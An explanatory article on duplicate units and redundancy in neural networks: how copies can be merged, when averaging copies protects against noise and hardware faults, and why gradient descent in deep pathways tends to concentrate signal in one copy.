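# Duplicate mappings in neural networks: when copies aid robustness and when training removes them

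## What counts as a duplicate mapping in a neural network?

A duplicate mapping is a part of a neural network that computes the same output from the same input as another part of that network. The part may be a single neuron, a chain of weights or a whole block of layers. Aircraft engineers install duplicates on purpose so that the aircraft keeps working when a part fails. In neural networks, duplicates are mostly a by-product of training, which can also remove them.

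Researchers usually discuss such parts as a form of redundancy, a term whose meaning differs between fields. In *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025) trace the term from information theory, where it meant wasted capacity, to neuroscience, where it came to mean fault tolerance, and then to machine learning, where it covers both correlated features and surplus parameters. A claim that redundancy helps a network means little unless its author specifies which sense applies.

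### Units, pathways and training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers. Its smallest working part is the unit, or neuron (in image networks, the filter). A unit multiplies each input by an incoming weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed curve, the activation function, to the total. It passes the result on through its outgoing weights. Two activation functions come up repeatedly below. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that maps any total to a value between −1 and 1, and ReLU leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and a layer between the network's input and output is a hidden layer.

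For a single input x and h hidden tanh units, the whole network is

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕ tanh(bₕx + cₕ),

where unit i has incoming weight bᵢ, bias cᵢ and outgoing weight aᵢ, and d is the bias of the output. The notation is that of Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, a study of when different weights give the same function.

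A pathway is a chain of weights or layers from input to output, and the network adds its output to those of parallel pathways. If the pathways have no activation functions, the network is linear, and a pathway with one weight in each of L layers multiplies its input by the product of those weights, called the pathway strength, s. For example, a pathway with weights 0.5 and 0.6 and one with weights 0.3 and 1 both have strength 0.3, so they are the same mapping even though their weights differ. Together, n of these linear pathways with strengths s₁, …, sₙ act like a single pathway of strength s₁ + … + sₙ.

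Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and the gradient is the list of slopes of that loss with respect to each weight. Gradient descent moves each weight a small distance against its slope, scaled by the step size. Computing the gradient on the full data takes a lot of computation, so practitioners estimate it from a small random batch of examples at each step. The random error in this estimate is called gradient noise. Many practitioners also add weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which pulls every weight towards zero. The loss on the data depends only on the function the network computes, but weight decay depends on the weights themselves, so the penalty can differ between networks that compute the same function with and without duplicates.

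### Exact duplicates and the merging rule

Exact duplicates are units with the same incoming weights and the same bias. Take two tanh units that both have incoming weight 2 and bias −1, with outgoing weights 0.3 and 0.5. At x = 1 each computes tanh(1), about 0.762. One contributes 0.228 to the output and the other 0.381, which makes 0.609 after rounding. A single unit with outgoing weight 0.8 would contribute 0.609 too. Nothing hangs on the choice of x, because

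0.3 tanh(2x − 1) + 0.5 tanh(2x − 1) = 0.8 tanh(2x − 1)

for every x. In general, n exact duplicates merge into one unit whose outgoing weight is the sum of theirs.

Read from right to left, the equation splits one unit into two, whose outgoing weights can be any pair with the same sum. Outgoing weights of 0.4 and 0.4 give the same function as 0.3 and 0.5, 0.8 and 0, or 10.4 and −9.6. The loss is therefore flat along the line a₁ + a₂ = 0.8, and no amount of data can favour one point on it over another. The split depends instead on the starting weights, the noise in training, or a penalty. If both units keep their incoming weights, weight decay favours the even split, because the squared outgoing weights add up to 0.32 for that split, 0.34 for 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.64 for 0.8 and 0. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe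 and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this, giving conditions under which a preference for the smallest weights removes the ambiguity in a network's hidden activity.

*Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) lists four ways a small tanh network can have an unnecessary hidden unit, and duplication is one of them. A unit may have an outgoing weight of zero, so it contributes nothing. It may have an incoming weight of zero, so it contributes a constant, which the output bias can absorb. It may share its incoming weight and bias with another unit. Or it may have exactly the negatives of another unit's incoming weight and bias, in which case the two can be merged by subtracting one outgoing weight from the other, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that this list is complete for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units.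 If none of the four conditions holds, no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function.

ReLU units need a slightly wider definition of a duplicate. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, so two units whose incoming weights and biases differ only by a positive factor can still be merged by adjusting the outgoing weights for that factor. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that this rescaling does not work for tanh.

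Exact duplicates are rare, because weights drawn at random have probability zero of coinciding. Real networks contain near-duplicates instead. Farrugia-Roberts argues that the exact case still matters, because training does not draw weights at random and because a network close to a mergeable one is itself approximately mergeable. Near-duplicates are harder to group, however. Sorting the units by their weights finds exact duplicates quickly. With near-duplicates, unit A can be close to B and B close to C while A and C are too far apart to merge, so the units can be grouped in different ways. Finding the best grouping is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. The hard cases in the proof are contrived, and a simple greedy grouping may well be good enough in practice.

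### Four kinds of redundancy, and how to detect them

A surplus unit need not be a duplicate, and the tests that researchers use do not all pick up the same thing.

The natural test for **exact and near duplicates** is to compare weights. In *Reducing Duplicate Filters in Deep Neural Networks*, RoyChowdhury, Sharma and Learned-Miller trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They measured the cosine similarity between the incoming weight vectors of each pair of units, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They then linked every pair above a threshold and counted the connected groups. In a fully connected network with 500 first-layer units, a threshold of 0.9 left 277 groups. That threshold is fairly loose, since it allows an angle of about 26 degrees. Merging each group into one unit gave better evidence of duplication,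 because the fully connected networks lost most of their first-layer units with little loss of accuracy. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, had few near-duplicates, and lowering the threshold far enough to merge many filters damaged the networks. Cosine similarity also ignores the bias and the length of the weight vector, although the length matters only for tanh units and not for ReLU units.

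Units with different weights can still agree on all the data. *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks* (2023) accordingly defines its condition for a redundant unit on the sample, requiring two units' totals to match, up to sign, on every observation. Suppose two input columns are equal throughout a data set. A unit that reads only one column and a unit that reads only the other have a cosine similarity of zero, but their activations have a correlation of 1. Their activations will differ on the first new input where the columns differ. Comparing activations therefore finds a pair that comparing weights would miss, but the finding holds only for inputs like those in the sample.

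A **linear combination** is a unit whose activity on the data equals a weighted sum of the activities of several others. If unit 3 always equals unit 1 plus unit 2, one can delete unit 3 and add its outgoing weight to those of units 1 and 2. Pairwise correlations can miss this, since a unit that sums 25 uncorrelated units of equal variance has a correlation of only 0.2 with each of them. The right test is linear reconstruction, which measures how well the other units' activities predict this one's, or how few directions account for nearly all the variation in the layer. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, call a unit redundant in this sense, and prunable if the network can lose it with little change in output. The reconstruction has to use activations rather than incoming weights. The incoming weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are linearly dependent, but no two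 of them are parallel, and the units' outputs after tanh are linearly independent. RoyChowdhury and colleagues similarly warn that a matrix can have low rank without containing duplicates, although many duplicates do imply a low rank.

**Functional redundancy** is a looser category still. It covers parts with different weights, and perhaps different methods, that can do the same job on the inputs that matter. Casper and colleagues give an example in which each input is a string of N + 1 bits. The first bit is the correct label, and in every example it equals the parity of the other bits (whether the number of ones is odd). One hidden unit can copy the first bit, or 2ᴺ hidden units can compute the parity, one for each possible pattern. The two circuits always agree on this data, but they disagree if only the first bit is flipped. They are redundant as whole circuits, although no single unit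 in the parity circuit resembles the copying unit. Larger groups can also replace one another, as the clones that form in very wide networks do. A backup component is a special case that normally contributes little and takes over when another part is removed. Its activity beforehand may not reveal this role, so the only sure test is ablation, which means switching off the main part and checking whether the backup's contribution rises.

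An **idle unit** has no effect on the network's output, so an engineer can remove it, but it does not duplicate anything. Its outgoing weights may be zero, its activity may always be zero, or later layers may discard its signal. Removing the unit and checking whether the output changes is enough to tell whether it is idle.

However, removal gives misleading results for the other kinds, and the two tanh units above show why. The table lists the factor that multiplies tanh(2x − 1) in the output for several pairs of outgoing weights.

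| Outgoing weights | Both present | First removed | Second removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10.4 and −9.6 | 0.8 | −9.6 | 10.4 | 0 |
| 5 and −5 | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 |

All four pairs are exact duplicates and can be merged without loss. The second row is the only one where you can simply remove a unit without changing anything. The third row follows a construction by Casper and colleagues, who use large opposite weights to build duplicates that can't be removed individually. In the last row the units cancel each other, so removing either one ruins the network but removing both does no harm. With a main part and its backup, the network survives losing either one but fails if it loses both. An experimenter who removes parts only one at a time will therefore conclude that a cancelling pair is essential and that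 a backed-up function is unimportant.

### Swapping hidden units

Swapping two hidden units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function a network computes, because the output is a sum over hidden units and the order of the terms doesn't matter (*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, 2026). A layer of h units therefore has h! equivalent orderings, which is over 3.6 million for ten units. Robert Hecht-Nielsen described this symmetry in 1990, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the many others found since. Units can be swapped at any setting of the weights, but outgoing weight can be shifted between duplicates only where their incoming weights coincide, which is why *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists this second symmetry among "accidental symmetries".

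Duplicate units can stay identical during training. If two units have all the same weights, including outgoing ones, swapping them does not change the network, so the loss has the same gradient with respect to each unit's weights. Gradient descent then changes both units by the same amount, and they remain identical after every step. Small batches do not separate them, because both units are trained on the same batch, and neither does weight decay. Only something that treats the two units differently can separate them, such as random starting weights or dropout, which randomly switches off individual units.

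Matching incoming weights are not enough to keep two units exact duplicates during training. The gradient for a unit's incoming weight contains its outgoing weight as a factor, so if the outgoing weights are 0.3 and 0.5, the second unit's incoming weight changes five thirds as fast as the first's. The units stop being exact duplicates at the next step unless the gradient is zero.

Spare units also change the shape of the set of networks that compute the same function. For a tanh network with no spare units, the weight settings that compute its function are isolated points, related by swapping units and flipping the signs of their weights. Farrugia-Roberts proves that one spare unit is enough to connect all these settings by continuous paths along which the function never changes. An idle unit has zero outgoing weight, so its incoming weights can be changed to match a working unit's without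 affecting the function. The two units are then duplicates, and the outgoing weight can shift gradually from the original to the copy, with the sum held fixed, until the original is idle. Repeating these steps, with the idle unit as temporary storage, swaps any two working units. Copies therefore let training move between equivalent networks without changing the function. When at least half the units are spare, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two equivalent networks.

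### Useful copies and surviving copies

Whether copies are useful is a separate question from whether training keeps them. Suppose one of the two tanh units fails at random. If the outgoing weights are 0.4 and 0.4, the network loses half of the pair's contribution whichever unit fails. If they are 0.8 and 0, it loses either all of the contribution or none. The average outgoing weight lost is 0.4 in both cases, but the average squared loss of weight is 0.16 for the even split and 0.32 for the uneven one. The even split is therefore better when failures are expected and large errors are especially harmful. However, ordinary training includes no such failures, and the training loss is the same for both splits.

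Training can remove useful copies, and the copies that survive may not be useful. When Casper and colleagues trained networks to memorise images with random labels, wider networks still had more redundant units, even though nothing they learned could carry over to new images.

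## When do copies protect a network's output from noise and damage?

Whether copies help a finished network depends on how the errors in one copy relate to the errors in the others. Suppose n copies of a unit compute the same signal and the network averages their outputs. Copy i outputs the signal plus an error eᵢ. Each error is zero on average and has variance v, and any two errors have correlation r, so their covariance is rv. Adding up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances gives the variance of the average:

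Var[(e₁ + … + eₙ)/n] = [nv + n(n − 1)rv]/n² = v(r + (1 − r)/n).

With v = 1, r = 0.2 and n = 10, the variance is 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28. A hundred copies reduce it to 0.208, and no number of copies reduces it below 0.2. Ten copies with this correlation reduce the variance as much as about 3.6 independent copies would, and an unlimited number would reduce it only as much as five independent copies.

When r is positive, each error behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance rv, the same in every copy, and a private part with variance (1 − r)v. Averaging divides the variance of the private part by n and leaves the shared part unchanged. Adding the copies' outputs instead gives the same signal-to-noise ratio, because it multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor.

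### Private noise and shared noise

Private noise is common in analogue hardware, where physical quantities such as currents or light intensities represent numbers and each artificial neuron fluctuates a little on its own. *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks* (2019) uses numerical simulations to compare private noise with noise that is identical across a layer. Private noise lowered the signal-to-noise ratio only moderately, because the connections to the next layer averaged it out. Shared noise did much more harm.

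According to the same study, noise can be private to a neuron in one layer but shared in the next, because every later neuron that receives its output also receives its fluctuations. Two copies of a second-layer unit therefore cannot remove noise from the first layer, however little noise they add themselves. To remove it, the duplicated part of the network has to include the neurons where the noise arises.

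Shared noise needs a different remedy from private noise. In *Noise mitigation strategies in physical feedforward neural networks*, Semenova and Brunner (2022) propose pooling groups of neurons to deal with private noise and adding a "ghost neuron" to deal with shared noise. A ghost neuron picks up the same noise as its neighbours but receives no input signal, so unlike a copy, it can be used to subtract the noise without also subtracting the signal. Suppose neuron i outputs xᵢ + c, where c is the shared noise, and a unit in the next layer receives it with weight wᵢ. The noise reaching that unit is c times the sum of the weights. If the ghost neuron outputs c alone, connecting it with a weight of minus that sum cancels the noise exactly. *Impact of white noise in artificial neural networks trained for classification* (2024) tested this on trained classifiers. A ghost neuron with an unadjusted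 connection did not help, but with the right correction the classifier kept its noise-free accuracy at any strength of shared additive noise.

### Corrupted and adversarial inputs

Exact duplicates that read the same blurred photograph respond to it identically, so for errors that come from the input, r = 1 and the variance stays at v for any n. Copies would help if each had its own camera, since the noise in one sensor is mostly independent of the noise in another.

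Exact duplicates also give no protection against adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network err. By the merging rule, a network with exact duplicates computes the same function as the smaller network without them, so any alteration that fools one also fools the other. Near-duplicates might help, because they may respond differently to an altered input even if they agree on clean data. The benefit then depends on how correlated their errors are on such inputs. The hardware simulations are the closest test of this idea, but they injected noise into neurons instead of corrupting images, so they support the averaging argument without measuring r for any real corruption.

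Copies also can't correct a mistake they have all learned. If each of ten copies misclassifies a certain handwritten 7 as a 1, their average will too. Averaging separately trained models is more promising, because their mistakes may differ.

### Units that fail

The same analysis applies to damage if a failed unit outputs zero. If n units each carry 1/n of a signal of strength 1, and each fails independently with probability 0.05, the variance of each unit's contribution is 0.05 × 0.95/n² = 0.0475/n². Summing over n units gives an output variance of 0.0475/n. Going from one unit to five lowers this variance from 0.0475 to 0.0095, but raises the chance that at least one unit fails from 5% to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

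| Units | Signal lost if one fails | Output variance | Chance that at least one fails | Chance of losing more than half the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.0475 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.0238 | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.0095 | 23% | 0.12% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.0048 | 40% | 0.0003% |

Copies make failures more frequent but less serious. This helps a classifier that still gives the right answer with a fifth of one signal missing, but it is a disadvantage if every failure requires a repair. Adding copies doesn't change the average output, which is 0.95 for every n. If the failure rate is known, dividing the outgoing weights by 0.95 corrects this. The calculation also assumes that the units fail independently. If all five share a power line and fail together, the variance is again 0.0475.

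It also assumes that the surviving units carry on as before, but in some systems they compensate for the loss. *Intrinsic Numerical Robustness and Fault Tolerance in a Neuromorphic Algorithm* (2026) tests an algorithm for scientific computing whose artificial neurons communicate by brief pulses, or spikes. On its example problem, up to about 90% of the spikes could go missing at each step before accuracy fell appreciably, and adding redundancy made the algorithm more robust. A passive layer that lost 90% of its contributions would on average deliver a tenth of its signal. The algorithm did far better because individual neurons adjusted their firing to keep the solution accurate, so redundancy alone does not explain its tolerance.

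A unit stuck at a large value is much worse than a dead one, which outputs 0. Suppose each of n units normally outputs 1 and has an outgoing weight of 1/n. A dead unit lowers the total by 1/n, but a unit stuck at 10 raises it by 9/n. With five units, one stuck at 10 raises the total from 1 to 2.8. Keeping the error down to 0.1 takes ten units if one is dead and ninety if one is stuck at 10. If every unit has a 5% chance of sticking at 10, the average total is 1.45 however many units there are. Tanh units are less vulnerable than ReLU units because their output is bounded, although a hardware fault after the activation function can still produce a value outside that bound.

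*The Image Identification Application with HfO2-Based Replaceable 1T1R Neural Networks* describes a network that recognises handwritten digits and stores its weights in memristors, devices that keep the electrical conductance they are set to. Memristors that failed at low conductance had little effect on accuracy, but those that failed at high conductance reduced it sharply. Averaging copies is a poor defence against high-conductance faults. Taking the median of several copies, or a majority vote, would ignore a single extreme value, but neither is a weighted sum, so an ordinary layer does not compute them on its own.

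### Von Neumann's majority votes

The theory of building reliable machines from unreliable parts began with voting. John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that appeared in print in 1956, considered networks of simple on–off parts, each of which gives the wrong output with probability ε. His first method runs three copies of a machine on the same input and passes their outputs to a part that reports the majority. If each copy is wrong independently with probability η, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. For η = 0.1 that is 0.028. The voting part can fail as well, so the full error probability is

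ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³),

which comes to about 0.037 when ε = 0.01.

Repeated voting holds errors down only if ε is below 1/6. Above that, the voters introduce errors faster than they remove them, and the output's chance of being wrong approaches 50%. The 1/6 limit applies to a part that votes on three copies of one message. Parts that do the computing receive different messages, whose errors add up. With these parts included, von Neumann's construction works for any circuit without feedback only if ε is below about 0.73%. It also needs an impractical number of parts. Each further step in the longest chain of operations triples the number, so a computation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts.

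His second method, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires. In his example, a bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are active and "no" if at most 7% are. Between computing steps, the bundle passes through a restoring stage made of parts that each take the majority of three wires. If 7% of the wires are wrong and these parts work perfectly, about 1.4% are wrong afterwards. With ε = 0.5%, he estimated that the chance of a multiplexed operation malfunctioning is about 3% for bundles of 1,000 wires and less than one in a billion for bundles of 10,000. To run for eight hours between errors, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires, which von Neumann called impractical for the technology of the day. Warren McCulloch, looking back on this work in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, writes that von Neumann was unhappy with the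 result because it required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

This protection depends on independent errors. In von Neumann's design, each majority part's output has to split into three wires to keep the bundle at full size, and those three wires always agree. A vote among them would correct nothing, just as averaging doesn't reduce noise when errors are perfectly correlated (r = 1). He therefore shuffled the wires between stages so that each vote would use wires with separate histories. He also admitted that it was unrealistic to assume a constant error probability, the same for every neuron and unaffected by its past inputs.

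Large bundles make voting much more reliable because a bundle has only two valid messages, and the restoring stage can push it back towards the nearer one. Von Neumann also considered using the active fraction of a bundle to represent a continuous quantity. The noise then falls only as 1/√N, as the variance formula predicts for r = 0, and 20,000 wires give an error of about 1%. Units in most neural networks pass on continuous values, so copying them reduces noise at this slower rate.

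### Spare units and replicated units

A neural network's size does not guarantee that it will tolerate damage. In *Relations between fault tolerance and internal representations for multi-layer perceptrons*, Emmerson and Damper (1992) observed that people often mention fault tolerance as an intrinsic property of neural networks but rarely study it. They argued that it must depend on how training spreads the internal representation over the network. A year later, in *Determining and improving the fault tolerance of multilayer perceptrons*, they damaged networks of different sizes trained on a coin-classification task. Networks with hidden units withstood damage considerably better than a network without any, even when they had fewer adjustable weights. Emmerson and Damper had also expected more hidden units to make networks much more tolerant, but excess units seemed, if anything, to be a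 liability.

The likely reason is that ordinary training never penalises a network for being fragile, as in the earlier example of the two tanh units. Instead of becoming copies, extra units may take on small parts of the task that no other unit performs, so each adds another possible point of failure. Dropout does penalise fragility, because it makes units fail at random during training.

*Simple versus Short*, a forum post on Bayesian statistics, shows that in an idealised setting where the candidates are computer programs, Bayesian learning can favour a program that corrects its own errors over an equally long and accurate one that does not. One way to correct errors is to run a program several times and take a majority vote. However, the post says that nobody knows whether neural network training has the same preference, and Emmerson and Damper's networks show no sign of it.

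Their remedy, which they called augmentation, made the excess hidden units provide fault tolerance after all. Dhananjay Phatak and Israel Koren extended this deliberate approach in *Complete and Partial Fault Tolerance of Feedforward Neural Nets* (1995). They replicate the hidden units of a trained network, and the output units sum the copies' contributions, so no separate voter is needed. If the copies keep their full outgoing weights, n copies multiply the total input to an output unit by n, so the unit's bias must also be multiplied by n to leave the decision unchanged.

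Phatak and Koren proved that a network needs at least threefold redundancy to withstand every possible single fault. For example, suppose n copies each output +1 and the network's answer is the sign of their sum. If one copy sticks at −1, the sum is n − 2, which is zero for two copies and positive for three.

Most networks need many more copies than that, because the contributions of their hidden units partly cancel. Suppose one hidden unit contributes +5 to the output and another contributes −4, leaving a margin of 1. With n copies of both, the total is n. If one copy of the first unit sticks at −5, the total drops by 10, so the answer keeps its sign only when n is at least 11. Three complete networks with a reliable majority vote would survive the same fault. Phatak and Koren therefore concluded that triplication with voting is usually the best choice for complete tolerance. Partial tolerance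 requires far fewer added units. Their networks already survived many faults without any, and the first round of replication improved tolerance more than any later round.

### Redundancy in current hardware

Triplication with voting is still the typical protection against soft errors, which corrupt a stored number without breaking the device and can be caused by radiation. *ESupNNet* (2026) notes that triplication in theory gives full fault tolerance, but requires extra power and more than double the resources. Engineers can reduce this overhead by protecting only selected parts of a network, since not every error leads to a wrong answer. Later layers can dampen an error, and what remains may not change the final classification.

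Memristor chips are a harder case, because their devices are noisy and prone to sticking. In *Layer Ensemble Averaging for Improving Memristor-Based Artificial Neural Network Performance*, Yousuf, Hoskins and colleagues (2024) trained a small three-layer network in software and reduced its weights to −1, 0 and 1. They then wrote each layer several times onto a chip with 20,000 memristors. Averaging the copies reduces the small variation between working devices set to the same value. Stuck devices would distort the average, so the method leaves out any row of a copy that contains one.

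With one good copy of each row, the network on the chip was less accurate than a simple linear classifier. Three good copies brought it close to its software accuracy, and further copies added almost nothing. The published version, *Layer ensemble averaging for fault tolerance in memristive neural networks* (2025), reports that accuracy rose from 61% to 72%, less than one percentage point below that of the software network. Because the copies all carry the same trained weights, they should restore accuracy lost in hardware but not correct the software network's own mistakes.

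To study stuck devices separately, Yousuf and colleagues simulated chips on which all other devices worked perfectly. One good copy of each row was then enough for the network to match its software accuracy with up to 35% of devices stuck at high conductance. At 40%, the mapping procedure sometimes could not find a good copy of every row, and accuracy fell well below that of the linear classifier. This protection depends on finding the stuck devices beforehand. The test also covered only two versions of a toy classification problem and a network of 21 units, and the averaging ran in software on a separate processor.

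## What does gradient descent do with two nearly equal copies?

Two units that share all their weights, including the outgoing ones, stay identical during training, but networks rarely start with such pairs. Random initialization makes both the incoming and outgoing weights differ slightly between units. Different inputs also separate copies, because the gradient of an incoming weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. If two identical units each receive input from a different noisy camera, their weights start to diverge at the first training step.

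Training can close a small gap between the two copies, or widen it until one copy produces nearly all of the output. The number of layers in each copy strongly influences which happens, and linear pathways show why.

### How parallel pathways grow

Suppose each of a pathway's L layers starts with the same weight u, so the pathway's strength is s = u^L. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the same arrangement with matrices in place of single weights. Several such pathways run in parallel, and the network should multiply its input by 1. The error e is 1 minus the sum of the strengths. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, the loss is ½e².

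With very small steps, training follows a smooth curve along which each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss. A small change in one layer weight changes s by that amount times the product of the other L − 1 weights, so

rate of change of u = u^(L−1) e.

Every layer in the pathway has this same rate, so the layers stay equal to one another. The strength changes through all L layers at once, and each layer contributes u^(L−1) times u^(L−1) e. Since u^(2L−2) equals s^(2−2/L), the total is

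rate of change of s = L s^(2−2/L) e.

Dividing by s gives the percentage growth rate, L s^(1−2/L) e. The error e is the same for every pathway, so any difference in percentage growth comes from the factor s^(1−2/L).

Each pathway's percentage growth rate is proportional to its strength raised to a power that depends on the number of layers. With one layer, the power is −1. Both pathways gain the same absolute amount, which is a larger percentage for the weaker one, so the ratio of the stronger to the weaker shrinks towards 1. With two layers, the power is 0, so both grow by the same percentage and the ratio stays constant. With three or more layers, the power is positive, so the stronger pathway grows by a larger percentage and the ratio rises until no error remains.

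Kim and Lee give a different exponent, writing the ratio of two pathways' growth rates as the ratio of their strengths raised to the power L − 1. That exponent applies to the ratio of layer weights. For the ratio of strengths, the exponent is 2 − 2/L, which is always below 2. Both exponents exceed 1 exactly when L is at least 3, so the qualitative conclusion still holds, but the size of the effect differs greatly. At 20 layers, the exponents are 19 and 1.9.

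### What a 10% head start is worth

The table gives the outcome for two pathways whose layer weights start 10% apart.

| Layers | Starting layer weights | Shares of total strength at the start | Final shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 and 0.10 | 52% and 48% | 50.5% and 49.5% |
| 2 | 0.11 and 0.10 | 55% and 45% | 55% and 45% |
| 3 | 0.11 and 0.10 | 57% and 43% | 87% and 13% |
| 3 | 0.011 and 0.010 | 57% and 43% | 99.9% and 0.1% |
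| 4 | 0.11 and 0.10 | 59% and 41% | 99.7% and 0.3% |

In the three-layer case, each pathway's weight u grows at the rate u²e, so its reciprocal 1/u falls at the rate e. Because e is the same for both pathways, the difference between their reciprocals stays constant. Starting weights of 0.11 and 0.10 have reciprocals of 9.09 and 10, which differ by 0.91. Training ends when the pathways' strengths, u³, add up to 1. The only weights that meet both conditions are about 0.953 and 0.511, which give strengths of 0.87 and 0.13.

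Starting with weights ten times smaller makes the difference between the reciprocals ten times larger, about 9.1. The stronger pathway's layer weight ends close to 1, so the weaker pathway's reciprocal ends near 10.1 and its layer weight near 0.099. The weaker pathway's layer weight grew almost tenfold, then stopped because the stronger pathway had removed the error driving both. Smaller starting weights give the stronger pathway's lead more time to compound, but they also slow learning, and the second three-layer run takes roughly ten times as long as the first.

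Every split in the table has a final training loss of zero but, as with the two tanh units earlier, the uneven splits are more fragile. If one pathway, chosen at random, later fails, the average squared drop in strength is 0.25 for an even split, 0.38 for the 87–13 split and 0.5 when one pathway carries practically everything. Deep pathways trained in this way lose most of the protection that a second copy could have given. The calculation assumes very small steps, gradients computed on the full data and no weight decay. Large steps can push the pathways back towards an even split.

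### Wide pathways with many features

Real pathways carry many signals at once. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022) show in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* that a wide linear network learns each feature of its data almost independently of the others. A feature here is a pattern in the inputs together with the pattern in the outputs that it predicts. Each pathway carries a given feature at its own strength, and these strengths must add up to a target set by the data. The one-number example above therefore applies to each feature separately.

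The simulations used two pathways with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. The task was to list the properties of eight items that formed a hierarchy. All eight shared one property, each half shared another, and so on down to properties that belonged to a single item. With two weight layers, the pathways divided the features roughly evenly. With three and four layers, the division was lopsided. With seven, each of the strongest features was almost entirely in one pathway. Networks with ReLU or tanh activation functions showed the same trend but needed longer training.

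Which pathway won a feature depended on the random starting weights. Winner-takes-all applies to each feature separately, so one pathway need not win them all. A seven-layer network can end up with some features in one pathway and the rest in the other. Damage to one pathway would then wipe out some features and leave others intact. If each feature were split evenly between the pathways, the same damage would weaken all of them. Shi and colleagues point to AlexNet, a 2012 image network that its designers divided between two graphics processors. One half learned mostly about colour and the other mostly about texture. This fits the theory, but it is a single observation on a nonlinear network, and many other things could have caused it.

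One part of the theory seems to contradict the table. In the limit of infinite width, Shi and colleagues find that the pathways share every feature evenly, whatever their depth. The explanation lies in how wide networks start. In suitable units, all layers except the last begin with a value of 1 for each feature, and only the last layer's value, p, begins near zero. In a pathway with L layers, p grows at the rate

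(1 + p²)^((L−1)/2) e.

While p is small, this is close to e for both pathways, so they gain equal amounts, much as single-layer pathways do. A larger p becomes a real advantage only once it is comparable to 1, and the advantage is greater in deeper pathways. Weak features may never reach that stage, which would explain why the strongest features showed the clearest concentration. As the network gets wider, the random difference between the two starting values of p shrinks to zero, which leaves nothing to amplify and makes winner-takes-all less extreme. In the table, dividing both starting weights by ten made it more extreme because the 10% gap between them remained.

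One copy can get a head start from its random initial weights or from a temporary fault in the other copy's pathway. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that such a fault early in training lets the intact pathway learn more of the feature, and that the effect is larger in deeper networks.

### Shallower and shared pathways

Pathways that start with equal strengths can still learn at different speeds if their depths differ. Kim and Lee point out that under small steps the shallower pathway learns faster and absorbs the signal. According to the growth equation, a three-layer pathway grows about six times as fast as a seven-layer one at a strength of 0.001, and more than 80 times as fast at one millionth. The order reverses once the strengths pass about 0.11, but by then the shallow pathway is usually far ahead. If both start at 0.001, the three-layer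 pathway finishes with about 99.8% of the signal. A deep copy of a shallow pathway is therefore unlikely to remain a copy under small-step training if both start with small strengths.

Sharing gives another kind of advantage. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, studied networks that are linear except for gates, which switch parts of the network on or off for each input. In their main example, signals must travel from M sources to M destinations, and every route requires the same mapping. With ten sources and ten destinations, there are 100 routes. A network could learn the mapping 100 times, in separate, duplicate pathways, or once, in a middle section that all the routes pass through.

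Gradient descent favours the shared section because every route that uses a weight adds to that weight's gradient. If P routes run through the same middle section, the middle weights learn at a speed proportional to P and the outer weights at a speed proportional to √P. With 100 routes, full sharing makes the middle weights learn 100 times as fast as they would in dedicated pathways, and the outer weights ten times as fast. When a network contains both arrangements, the shared one reduces the error first and leaves little for the dedicated pathways to learn.

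This bias towards sharing also helps the network generalise, which the training loss does not measure. In simulations with ten sources and ten destinations, Saxe and colleagues trained only some of the routes. The shared solution emerged reliably once each source had been trained with about 40% of the destinations, and the network then handled the untrained routes as well. The threshold was similar on versions of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with rotated inputs and rearranged outputs. These results required small starting weights. Networks with large starting weights learned the trained routes equally well, but they kept separate representations for each source and failed on untrained routes. Those separate copies would have given better protection against damage, however, because a fault in a shared section affects all 100 routes.

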